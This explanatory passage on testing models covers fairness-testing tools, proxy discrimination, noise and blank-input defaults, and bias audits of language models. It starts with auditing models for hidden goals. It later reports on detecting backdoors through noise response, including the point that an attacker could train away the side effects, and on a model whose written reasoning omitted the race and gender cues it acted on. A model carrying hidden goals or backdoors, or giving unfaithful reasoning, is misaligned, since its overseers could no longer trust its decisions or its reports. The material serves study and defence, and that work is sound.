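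The choice makes a large difference when an audit finds nothing. Marks told VentureBeat that a developer could give its model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would "provide some assurance". The amount depends on how good they are. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden fault, and d the chance that the auditors would find it. If they never accuse a sound model, the chance that a fault remains after they find nothing is

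p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the chance that a model has a fault before the audit, is 10%. If the auditors do as well as AuditBench's best tool on its easiest models, d, their chance of detecting a fault, is 86.6%, and the chance that a fault remains after they find nothing is 1.5%. If they only match the average on the hardest models, d is 22.2% and the chance is still 8%. Both results are optimistic, because an AuditBench agent succeeded if just one of its ten guesses was right.

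## Measuring discrimination with randomly generated applicants

Discrimination is easier to test for than unknown faults, partly because the assessor knows in advance what the evidence would look like. An assessor can send a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and if the decisions differ, that is evidence of discrimination. The test doesn't need a list of correct answers, so a computer can generate thousands of application pairs and test the model on them.

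### Two measures

Two measures of discrimination come from Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*:

group discrimination = (highest approval rate of any group) − (lowest approval rate of any group)

causal discrimination = (inputs whose outcome changes when only the protected attribute changes) / (all inputs)

If a model approves 65% of one group and 23% of another, its group discrimination is 42 percentage points. This measure is easy to explain, but it can miss unfair treatment. If changing the group from A to B turns an approval into a refusal for 10% of applications and a refusal into an approval for another 10%, the two effects cancel and group discrimination is zero. Causal discrimination, the share of applications whose decision changes with the group, is 20%.

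Galhotra and colleagues proved that group discrimination cannot exceed causal discrimination if every combination of the other inputs counts equally in every group. Real applicants don't meet this condition, because groups differ in income, age and where they live.

### Themis and random sampling

Galhotra and colleagues built both measures into a tool called Themis. The user supplies the model, the values that each field on the form can take, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. To measure causal discrimination, Themis then follows these steps:

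1. It fills in an application at random, with every permitted value of a field equally likely.
2. It changes the protected attribute to each of its other values in turn and leaves everything else alone.
3. If any of these changes alters the decision, it counts the application as a hit.
4. After a minimum number of applications, it works out the margin of error and stops once the margin is small enough.

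For group discrimination, Themis fixes the protected attribute at one value, fills in the other fields at random and records the approval rate. It repeats this for each value and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. Both procedures use the same stopping rule:

z × √(p(1 − p) / r) < ε

Here p is the rate so far, r is the number of applications tested, ε is the acceptable margin, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%).

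The 2017 experiments covered 20 models trained on two public datasets, US census records and German credit records. Twelve of the models used methods that other researchers had designed to prevent discrimination. One of these was a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender. Its group discrimination by gender was 0.52%, but its causal discrimination by gender was 11.27%. Its causal discrimination by race, which it was not trained to avoid, was 38.4%.

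The highest figure was 98.1%, for an ordinary model when Themis could change both race and country. It is this high partly because the definition counts an application as a hit if any of the many combinations of race and country changes the decision. The estimates also contain sampling error. For one model, Themis estimated group discrimination by gender at 8.9% and causal discrimination at 7.2%, although the theorem shows that the true group value cannot exceed the true causal value.

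Themis can also search for every set of attributes that a model discriminates against. Adding an attribute to a set never lowers its discrimination score, so once a set exceeds the user's threshold, Themis can skip all the larger sets that contain it. Skipping them reduced the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average. A few very large reductions dominate that average, and the geometric mean is 26.

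### How many applications are enough

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the stopping rule requires

r = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01²

The required sample size is largest when p is 50%, at 9,604 applications. If the true rate is 10%, about 3,460 are enough. Measuring group discrimination requires a separate sample for each group, and subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors. If two approval rates each have a margin of one point, the gap between them has a margin of about 1.4 points. Measuring the gap to within one point can take 19,208 applications per group.

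The rule fails when there are no hits. With p = 0 the calculated margin is also 0, so Themis would stop at the minimum sample and report no discrimination. A better approach is to calculate the highest true rate that could plausibly produce no hits. If the true rate is p, the chance of no hits in n random applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 applications without a hit, an assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

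That bound can still leave many discriminatory applications. One dataset used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible applications, and 0.1% of them is four trillion. Most possible applications describe people who will never apply, so the bound is also a poor guide to how many real applicants the model would treat unfairly.

### Searching around each hit

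Random sampling finds examples of discrimination slowly when they are rare, and an engineer may need thousands of them to retrain a model. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) addresses this with a two-stage tool called Aequitas. The first stage samples at random, as Themis does. The second starts from each hit and repeatedly moves one permitted field up or down by one unit, testing each new application with every value of the protected attribute. Models usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a hit are likely to be hits too.

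The simplest version of Aequitas picks the field and the direction at random. A "semi-directed" version learns which direction tends to produce hits, and a "fully directed" version also learns which fields to change.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six models that predict income from census data, with gender as the protected attribute. One was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, designed to be fair. On this model, random sampling produced hits 3.45% of the time and fully directed search produced them 70.32% of the time. On an ordinary support vector machine, the hit rate rose only from 0.18% to 1.22%. Adding some of the hits to the training data and retraining lowered the share of discriminatory inputs by an average of 43% across the six models.

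Aequitas learns one set of preferences for the whole model, although the fields that matter may differ from one applicant to another. ADF, a tool that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2020, uses gradients to choose the changes for each applicant separately, so it needs white-box access. They extended it in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021).

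ADF starts from a real record and creates a twin that differs only in the protected attribute, choosing the value that changes the model's output most. It then calculates the gradient of the training loss with respect to each permitted field, for both the record and the twin. If the two gradients for a field have the same sign, ADF moves that field one step in that direction in both. This tends to push the pair towards the boundary between approval and refusal, where the small difference caused by the protected attribute can put them on opposite sides. ADF tries up to ten such rounds per record.

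Once ADF has a hit, it does the reverse. It favours fields with small gradients, choosing each with a probability proportional to

1 / (|gradient for the record| + |gradient for the twin|)

Changing these fields barely moves either output, so the two decisions are likely to stay different.

Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 40.89% of ADF's distinct test cases were hits, compared with 18.22% for Aequitas. ADF also found about 25 times as many hits in total, partly because Aequitas often generated duplicates. ADF's advantage over a third tool, SG, was mostly speed. SG fits a simple decision tree around each input and solves for new test cases that would take a different path through the tree. In 500 seconds, SG's hit rate was 41.5%, almost the same as ADF's 42.8%, but ADF found 6.5 times as many hits.

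### Why a guided hit rate is not a measure of discrimination

ADF searches where hits are most likely, so its hit rate depends on the search as well as the model. A hit rate of 41% therefore doesn't mean that the model discriminates in 41% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also sampled the same models at random, so the two rates can be compared.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Hits in random sampling | Hits in ADF's search |
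|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Census, race | 9.8% | 40.4% |
| Census, age | 10.9% | 52.3% |
| Credit, gender | 7.7% | 23.5% |
| Credit, age | 27.9% | 58.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.6% | 52.1% |

The ratio of the guided rate to the random rate varies. It is about two for age in the credit data and eleven for age in the bank data. The two methods can also rank models differently. Random sampling finds discrimination by gender in the credit model more often than discrimination by age in the bank model, but the hit rate of ADF's guided search is more than twice as high for the bank model.

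Suppose, as an extreme case, that a loan model uses the applicant's group only when income is exactly 50, and that income can take 100 values. The true rate is then at most 1%. But after the first hit, a search that learns to keep income at 50 and change only the debt and the postcode could find a hit almost every time.

The bound for an empty result also applies only to random samples. If a guided search tries 3,000 applications and finds no discrimination, an assessor can't conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, because the search may have covered only the wrong region. Random sampling and guided search are therefore best used for different jobs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, measured rates on 100,000 randomly sampled inputs and used four guided tools as a separate test of its repaired models.

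### How current tools compare

Du and Chen ran one of the broadest recent comparisons. They tested six tools on eight datasets and four types of model, and gave each tool a budget of 10,000 distinct samples. Three tools were white-box. ADF and EIDIG use gradients, and NeuronFair looks for neurons associated with bias. The other three were black-box. These are the hit rates for gender in the census data.

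| Tool | Five-layer network | Six-layer network | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair (white-box) | 32.5% | 35.1% | 18.5% | 17.9% |
| EIDIG (white-box) | 30.8% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| ADF (white-box) | 27.2% | 29.1% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| ExpGA (black-box) | 26.7% | 26.6% | 18.1% | 15.3% |
| BREAM (black-box) | 25.0% | 27.0% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| SG (black-box) | 22.6% | 24.1% | 15.0% | 13.9% |

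White-box access helps much less on the two simpler types of model than on the neural networks. Du and Chen had to adapt the white-box tools to those simpler models, for example by using the logistic regression's coefficients in place of neuron activations.

Their own method, CausalFT, adds to existing tools. It uses the training data to estimate which permitted field the protected attribute influences most, such as marital status for age. When it creates a pair, it varies that field along with the protected attribute, then holds both fixed while the tool changes the rest of the form. Finally, it finds new partners for the samples so that each final pair differs only in the protected attribute. CausalFT improved the results in 93% of 1,296 comparisons, though the gains were often small. On the five-layer network above, it raised NeuronFair's hit rate from 32.5% to 36.1% but lowered ExpGA's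 from 26.7% to 24.9%.

For models made of many decision trees, an exact method can far outperform any of these searches. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes BoxQTE, which maps the whole region of inputs where discrimination occurs and then samples from it. On ten test problems, it took an average of 50 seconds, compared with an hour for each rival, and found 12 times as many discriminatory inputs as the best of them. Its lead over SG, a guided search, was larger than its lead over Themis, which samples at random, so guided search does not always beat random sampling in a fixed time.

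A bank should be careful about choosing a tool from such rankings. *Contexts Matter* (2024) found across 10,800 cases that changes in context generally had a significant effect on fairness testing results. *Dissecting Global Search* (2025) adds that existing tools are less effective on models that are already relatively fair, the kind a bank is most likely to submit for a final check. *Bita* (2025) cites evaluations that found broken dependencies and poor documentation in many tools, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that software companies rarely use fairness testing tools.

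### The proxy problem

All these tools can detect no discrimination in a model that treats two groups very differently. The loan model introduced earlier never reads the group field, but it lowers the score by 2 for a flagged postcode and approves at a score of 2 or more. Suppose every applicant's income exceeds their debt by 3. Applicants from ordinary postcodes score 3 and get a loan, while those from flagged postcodes score 1 and do not. In group A, 20% of applicants have a flagged postcode, compared with 80% in group B.

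| Test | Group A approved | Group B approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 80% | 20% | Group discrimination of 60 points |
| Real applicants, changing only the group field | 80% before and after | 20% before and after | Causal discrimination of 0 |
| Random applications, half of them with a flagged postcode | 50% | 50% | Group discrimination of 0 |

The third test hides the gap because it chooses the group and the postcode independently. A group's real approval rate is

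(share in ordinary postcodes × approval rate there) + (share in flagged postcodes × approval rate there)

The approval rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 80% for group A and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20% for group B. Independent sampling gives both groups the same share of flagged postcodes, so it makes their approval rates equal and the gap between them zero. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of this incorrect gap.

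Galhotra and colleagues were aware of the problem. They use the term "apparent discrimination" for either measure when an assessor applies it to a particular population instead of every possible input. Their example is the software that Amazon used in 2016 to decide where to offer free same-day delivery. It did not explicitly use race, but it often excluded minority neighbourhoods.

Changing the postcode as well would reveal the rule, but not which group it harms. To find that out, an assessor can sample from data in which the fields occur together as they do among real applicants. The simplest source is the bank's own records. An assessor can also choose a group first and then draw a postcode from that group's actual distribution, or train a generative model to invent plausible applicants. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes LIMI, which uses a generative model to produce natural-looking test cases.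 But LIMI searches near the decision boundary, so its hit rate is no better than ADF's as an estimate of how common discrimination is.

Realistic data has drawbacks. The bank needs to know each applicant's group, which it may not have recorded. It also can't create more real applicants to reduce the margin of error. With 400 applicants per group, the 60-point gap in the example has a margin of about 5.5 points, and with 25 per group it is 22 points. The margin of error matters most for small combined groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises audits that ignore this error and compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold, and proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group. A generative model can supply unlimited applicants, but it may get the relationship between group and postcode wrong,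 and a larger sample would not correct that.

Past records may also leave out people who expected a refusal and so did not apply, and they contain few examples of rare combinations of characteristics. A rule that discriminates only in a rare case may not show up in them. Random applications are better at finding such rules, so an assessor needs to test with both.

Pairs that differ in one field can also be unrealistic. If a form records a man as a "husband", changing only his sex produces a contradictory application, and the model's response to it may not matter in practice. (These are still valid forms, unlike the pure noise in the next section.) In *FairLay-ML* (2024), researchers checked 100 test cases by hand for this reason. They also asked people to write realistic alternatives to a test case, and the answers varied a lot. Some participants thought a separated person could still be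 recorded as a husband or wife.

### When fairness measures conflict

The 60-point gap is not enough to determine whether the loan model is unfair. The model scores perfectly on the causal measure but very badly on the group measure. The bank could bring both scores to zero by ignoring postcodes and approving everyone in the example, but it may have evidence that people in flagged postcodes repay less often.

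Suppose it approves a share a of applicants from ordinary postcodes and a share t from flagged ones, without considering the group. The gap between the groups is then

(0.8a + 0.2t) − (0.2a + 0.8t) = 0.6(a − t)

This is zero only if a = t, which means the postcode makes no difference to the chance of approval. If the bank wants to favour applicants from ordinary postcodes, it can't satisfy both measures.

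It could equalise the approval rates by treating the groups differently. If it also approved three-quarters of the group B applicants from flagged postcodes, 80% of each group would get a loan. But it would still refuse group A applicants with the same postcodes, incomes and debts. If the groups are the same size, half of all applicants have flagged postcodes, and the decision would depend on the group for three-quarters of them, so causal discrimination would rise from 0 to 37.5%.

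A third measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If everyone in ordinary postcodes would repay and nobody in flagged ones would, the original model passes, because it approves everyone in both groups who would repay. If everyone in all postcodes would repay, it fails, with a 60-point gap between the groups' approval rates. Random applications can't distinguish these two cases, because an invented applicant never repays or defaults. Even the bank's own records show repayment only for the people it approved.

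*From Laws to Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers should not choose a measure arbitrarily, and that the choice affects whether a test can serve as evidence in court. It discusses Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's proposal to use conditional demographic parity, which compares approval rates among people who are alike in legitimate respects. In the loan model, the result depends on what counts as legitimate. The gap is zero among applicants with the same income, debt and type of postcode, but 60 points among applicants with the same income minus debt. Before running the test, the bank therefore has to decide whether postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, and justify that decision. Otherwise it could report whichever figure looks better.

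## What noise and empty inputs show about a model's defaults

Randomly generated loan applicants still have an income, a debt and a postcode, but a cruder test gives the model an input with no relevant content, such as an image of random dots or a prompt with "N/A" in place of the question. Such an input gives no reason to prefer any answer, so if the model keeps giving the same one, that answer is its default. You can run the test without knowing any correct answers, and often with only black-box access. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, suggest testing with large amounts of random data if you don't know where to start debugging a model.

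Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on inputs that were less and less like their training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a default, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the model gave it for every input. For a classifier, this is the mix of labels in the training data. If 70% of a bank's past decisions were refusals, a network trained on them would tend to give a meaningless form a 70% probability of refusal. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to cause errors.

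A default is not always a fault. A model that reads medical scans may lean towards "healthy" on pure noise because most patients in its training data were healthy. An assessor should compare the default with how often each answer is right in practice, rather than automatically with an even split.

### Averaging noise images

White-noise analysis finds the patterns in the noise that lead to each answer. It comes from the study of perception, where researchers call it reverse correlation. Neuroscientists show an animal random patterns, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before. Psychologists ask a person which of two shapes, A or B, is in a noisy picture, and average the noise separately for each answer:

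template = (average noise when the answer was B) − (average noise when the answer was A)

Where the noise had no effect on the answer, the template is close to zero.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 1 (bright) or −1 (dark), and a model answers B whenever the first pixel is bright. The B images average (1, 0) and the A images average (−1, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the template (2, 0), which shows that only the first pixel matters. Now suppose the model answers B whenever the two pixels match. The B images are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average (0, 0), and so do the A images. The template is blank even though the answer depends entirely on the two pixels, because a template captures only the effect each pixel has separately.

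In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) trained a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then gave it a million images of pure noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were mostly easy to recognise as those digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares so much of its shape with other digits.

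Borji and Lin measured how much the templates contained by labelling each real test digit according to the template it matched best. This gave the right digit 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.1% for templates made by averaging real training images. The noise templates therefore contain only a little of what the network learned. A template's appearance is a poor guide to its content, since templates from logistic regression, a simpler model, did not look like digits at all but were right 47.6% of the time.

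The method worked less well on photographs. With ten classes of small colour photos, the averages did not resemble their classes. With 1,000 classes and a million noise images, one well-known network left 564 classes empty, and two others put every image in the same class. This may be partly because the noise images were much smaller than the photos the networks had trained on.

Borji and Lin also put a small mark on half the zeros in the training data and relabelled them as ones. A network trained on this data still classified clean digits almost perfectly, but its templates had a strong spot where the mark had been. This result is encouraging for an assessor who suspects tampering, though an attacker would normally corrupt a much smaller share of the data.

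Real photographs are closer to a model's normal inputs, but they make the averages less reliable. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* explains that the pixels of natural scenes are correlated in complicated ways, so reverse correlation can give the wrong answer unless the response is linear.

### Blank prompts and calibration

People can use a language model as a classifier by giving it a few worked examples and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the label words. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt. With two film reviews as examples, a small version of GPT-3 classified other reviews with 88.5% accuracy, but reversing the order of the examples reduced this to 51.3%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in ordinary text.

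To measure GPT-3's default preference between "Positive" and "Negative", Zhao and colleagues replaced the review in the prompt with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for this bias, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the higher result. A real review that gets 58% for "Positive" would then be labelled "Negative", because 58% is lower than the 61.8% that "N/A" gets.

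| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction simply raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

In 2021, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt included no worked examples. On film reviews, which the model already classified with 95.6% accuracy when given eight examples, calibration lowered accuracy slightly, to 95.3%.

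"N/A" is not always neutral, however. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards yes. Batch calibration avoids this by averaging the model's outputs over a batch of real inputs.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, how much calibration with blank inputs changed accuracy depended on the dataset.

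| Type of question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | +6.6 to +11.8 | −0.1 to +3.2 |
| Three choices | +8.7 to +11.7 | +1.2 to +4.4 |
| Four choices | −14.0 to −9.5 | −1.7 to −0.3 |

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had much less bias for calibration to correct. On four-choice questions, the base model had little bias, and calibrating with blank inputs introduced some. Bhatt and Ivanova's own method uses 100 real questions with known answers. Its corrections worked in only about 10% of attempts when reused with a different model or prompt, and 22% with a different dataset. An assessor therefore has to measure the default with the exact model, task and prompt that will be used.

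### Defaults in current models

Strong defaults persist in some recent models. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, the models labeled more than 80% of queries "circle" in 170 of 172 test conditions. Accuracy alone would not reveal this default, because a model that always gives the same label scores about 50% on a balanced test, the same as random guessing.

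Guo and Yuan also measured which label each model preferred when the prompt was empty except for the answer slot. This preference matched the direction of the collapse in 28 of 37 cases, clearly more than the half expected by chance. Calibration with "N/A" repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed conditions, while batch calibration restored the balance between labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36.

When a prompt gives almost no direction, language models tend to write about particular topics. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open-weight models near-empty prompts such as "Actually,". More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, while Llama models wrote more about literature than any other topic. These defaults don't measure ability. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but it isn't necessarily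 worse at legal tests. The results also depend on leaving out the usual chat formatting, because models given that formatting often just asked what the user wanted.

A request for a random choice also gives a model no reason to prefer either option. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.5 to pick one of two activities at random, and it tended to pick the one it had said it preferred. The bias was 0.82 without tools and 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flip function. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at maximum reasoning, showed no bias.

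For models that read images, the default can be dangerous. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from non-existent scans and skin photos, its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A hospital could get such a diagnosis if an image failed to upload.

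When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, its accuracy on three benchmarks fell, so it was probably no longer using the same cues. An assessor who wants to know what happens after a failed upload should therefore not tell the model that the image is missing.

Models respond very differently to a blank image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found that Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. The type of blank input can also matter, so testing only one type can miss part of a model's behaviour. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that it made little difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 73–75% of the time for black, white, grey and noise images. But in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), a small driving model chose the same action in 90% of cases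 when a grey rectangle replaced the road, and in only 10% when there was no image.

### Noise as a sign of tampering

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, used noise to look for backdoors. They found that noise pushed a backdoored network towards the attacker's target class, and that the network assigned this class with high confidence. Their score is

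T = (noise images whose top class has a probability above γ) / (all noise images)

where γ is a threshold such as 0.95. The assessor raises the strength of the noise and watches how fast T grows. Pure noise works about as well as noise added to real images, so the test needs no data. These are the scores for γ = 0.95 when the trigger was a small square patch.

| Network and images | Clean | Backdoored |
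|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 11% | 66–97% |
| ResNet, photos in 10 classes | 19% | 94–99.9% |
| WideResNet, photos in 10 classes | 0.4% | 96–99.9% |
| WideResNet, photos in 100 classes | 0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, photos in 100 classes | 0.3% | 44–99.9% |

Each test took less than two seconds, while other methods could take more than an hour. But Erichson and colleagues chose the noise strength for each network after seeing where the clean and backdoored scores were far apart, and their choices ranged from 4 to 100. A bank with one suspect model and no clean copy could not choose the strength this way. The table also has only one clean network per row, too few to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag a clean network.

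Clean models could plausibly trigger false alarms. Erichson and colleagues found that the score also grew with noise for a clean network early in its training. Borji and Lin's clean digit reader assigned most noise to one class, so this pattern alone does not prove tampering. If 96% of a model's training examples had the same label, the drift that Kang and colleagues describe could by itself raise a clean model's confidence above 95%.

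Later work on backdoors mostly used other methods. The final report of the TrojAI programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists weight analysis and trigger reconstruction as the two main strategies for detection. Erichson and Mahoney's team in the programme worked on weight statistics.

### Why noise is weak evidence about real use

A preference that a model shows on noise may disappear on real inputs. Guo and Yuan found that a model's default can change even on real queries, depending on whether the prompt includes worked examples. When the model iLLaDA had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", it leaned towards "safe" without examples, but answered "unsafe" to every query when given four or more.

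A clean result is also weak evidence. In the loan model, a blank form with zero income and zero debt scores 0 at an ordinary postcode and −2 at a flagged one. The bank rightly refuses both, so the decisions don't reveal the postcode rule. Noise is also very unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. If nine pixels must each have one exact value out of 256, a random image has about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of matching. Noise-response analysis instead looks for the backdoor's side effects, which an attacker who knew about the test could try to remove during training.

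An assessor can make the test more like real use by removing only the information that bears on the question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models defaulted to "male" when they had to name the gender of faceless figures pictured in various occupations, even occupations that people stereotypically associate with women. Female associations peaked in the middle-to-late layers and weakened towards the output, so for some occupations the model's internal default differed from the answer it gave.

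## Randomised prompts for measuring bias in language models

Employers who screen applicants with a language model give it full résumés, which rarely state a person's race or sex, so a name may be the only clue. Economists studying human recruiters had the same difficulty, and researchers have since adapted the economists' method, the correspondence experiment, to test language models.

### From job applications to prompts

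In a correspondence experiment, researchers randomly assign names to fictitious job applications, send them to real employers and compare how often each group gets a reply. Bertrand and Mullainathan published the best-known example in 2004, using job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), applications with distinctively White names in that study got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

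An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers usually vary the rest of the application too. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a program randomly chose the name, address, university, degree subject and work experience for 36,880 résumés, and researchers sent four in response to each of 9,220 job advertisements. Over that many applications, differences in education and experience average out between the groups being compared.

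A language model allows a cleaner comparison because each request can start with no memory of earlier ones, so a researcher can submit an identical résumé under both names. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test with 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and found that telling the model not to consider race or gender was an effective remedy for bias. A year later, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), these models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases.

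### What the design estimates

Suppose a researcher submits n pairs of identical résumés, one with a White-associated name and one with a Black-associated name. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a callback, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran 24,024 such pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. With b = 953 and c = 443, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. To check whether chance could explain a gap, they used McNemar's test:

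(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 186.

A factorial design varies several characteristics at once and tests every combination. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while changing only the founder's profile. The profiles combined two genders, six origins, three names for each pairing of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three university countries, giving 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 profiles. Facchini sent each one 25 times. The effect of gender is the average investment across the 108 female profiles minus the average across the 108 male ones. Every university appears equally often in both groups, so the university can't cause the difference. The same 5,400 answers also give the effect of an elite university and show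 whether that effect differs between men and women.

Sending more requests doesn't make up for having few names. With k names per group and m requests per name, the variance of a group's average is

(variance between names) / k + (variance between requests) / (k × m)

and raising m reduces only the second part. If callback rates for names within one group typically differ by 2 points, a comparison of three names with three others has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, even after a million requests. With 100 names per group, that minimum drops to 0.3.

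### Order, wording and model version

A provider's service can change while a test is running. In one of Facchini's runs, the advantage that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to founders from elite universities rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. That may have been chance, since it was one of 32 exploratory comparisons. But if a researcher tests all the men first and then all the women, any such change will look like bias. Sending the requests in random order prevents this. If a prompt shows two candidates, their positions should also be random, because a model may favour an option based on its place in the prompt.

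The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. In their own experiment, they asked models to estimate each candidate's salary, either from the entire profile or "based on the name only". The models received the full profile both times, but the name-only instruction widened the gap between estimates for men and women in eight of ten set-ups. A result from a single template may therefore apply only to that template.

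Researchers can't control what a provider runs under a given model name. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with the same dated model name and the same prompts. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Together, the nine effects he measured changed more than chance would explain. But no single change was significant once he treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the independent observations and corrected for multiple tests. The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way. An assessor should at least record the date and the version that the provider reports with each answer.

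### Adding a realistic hiring context

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that pass simple tests stay fair when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They began with the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and about 110 real IT résumés from another 2023 study, changing the names to signal race and gender. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

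With these simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Mistral's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta's description, the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all conditions, average gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial gaps.

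The effect of each added detail depended on the others. When the commercial models wrote out some reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but deleting those statements left gaps of similar size.

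The models' written reasoning would not have revealed their bias to a recruiter who read the explanations one at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

### Editing the internal directions

Karvonen and Marks then looked inside the open models for directions in the activations that correspond to race and gender. For race, the procedure at each layer is as follows:

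1. Run prompts about White and Black people from the Tamkin scenarios, and average the activations for each group to get r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2.
4. While the model screens résumés, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

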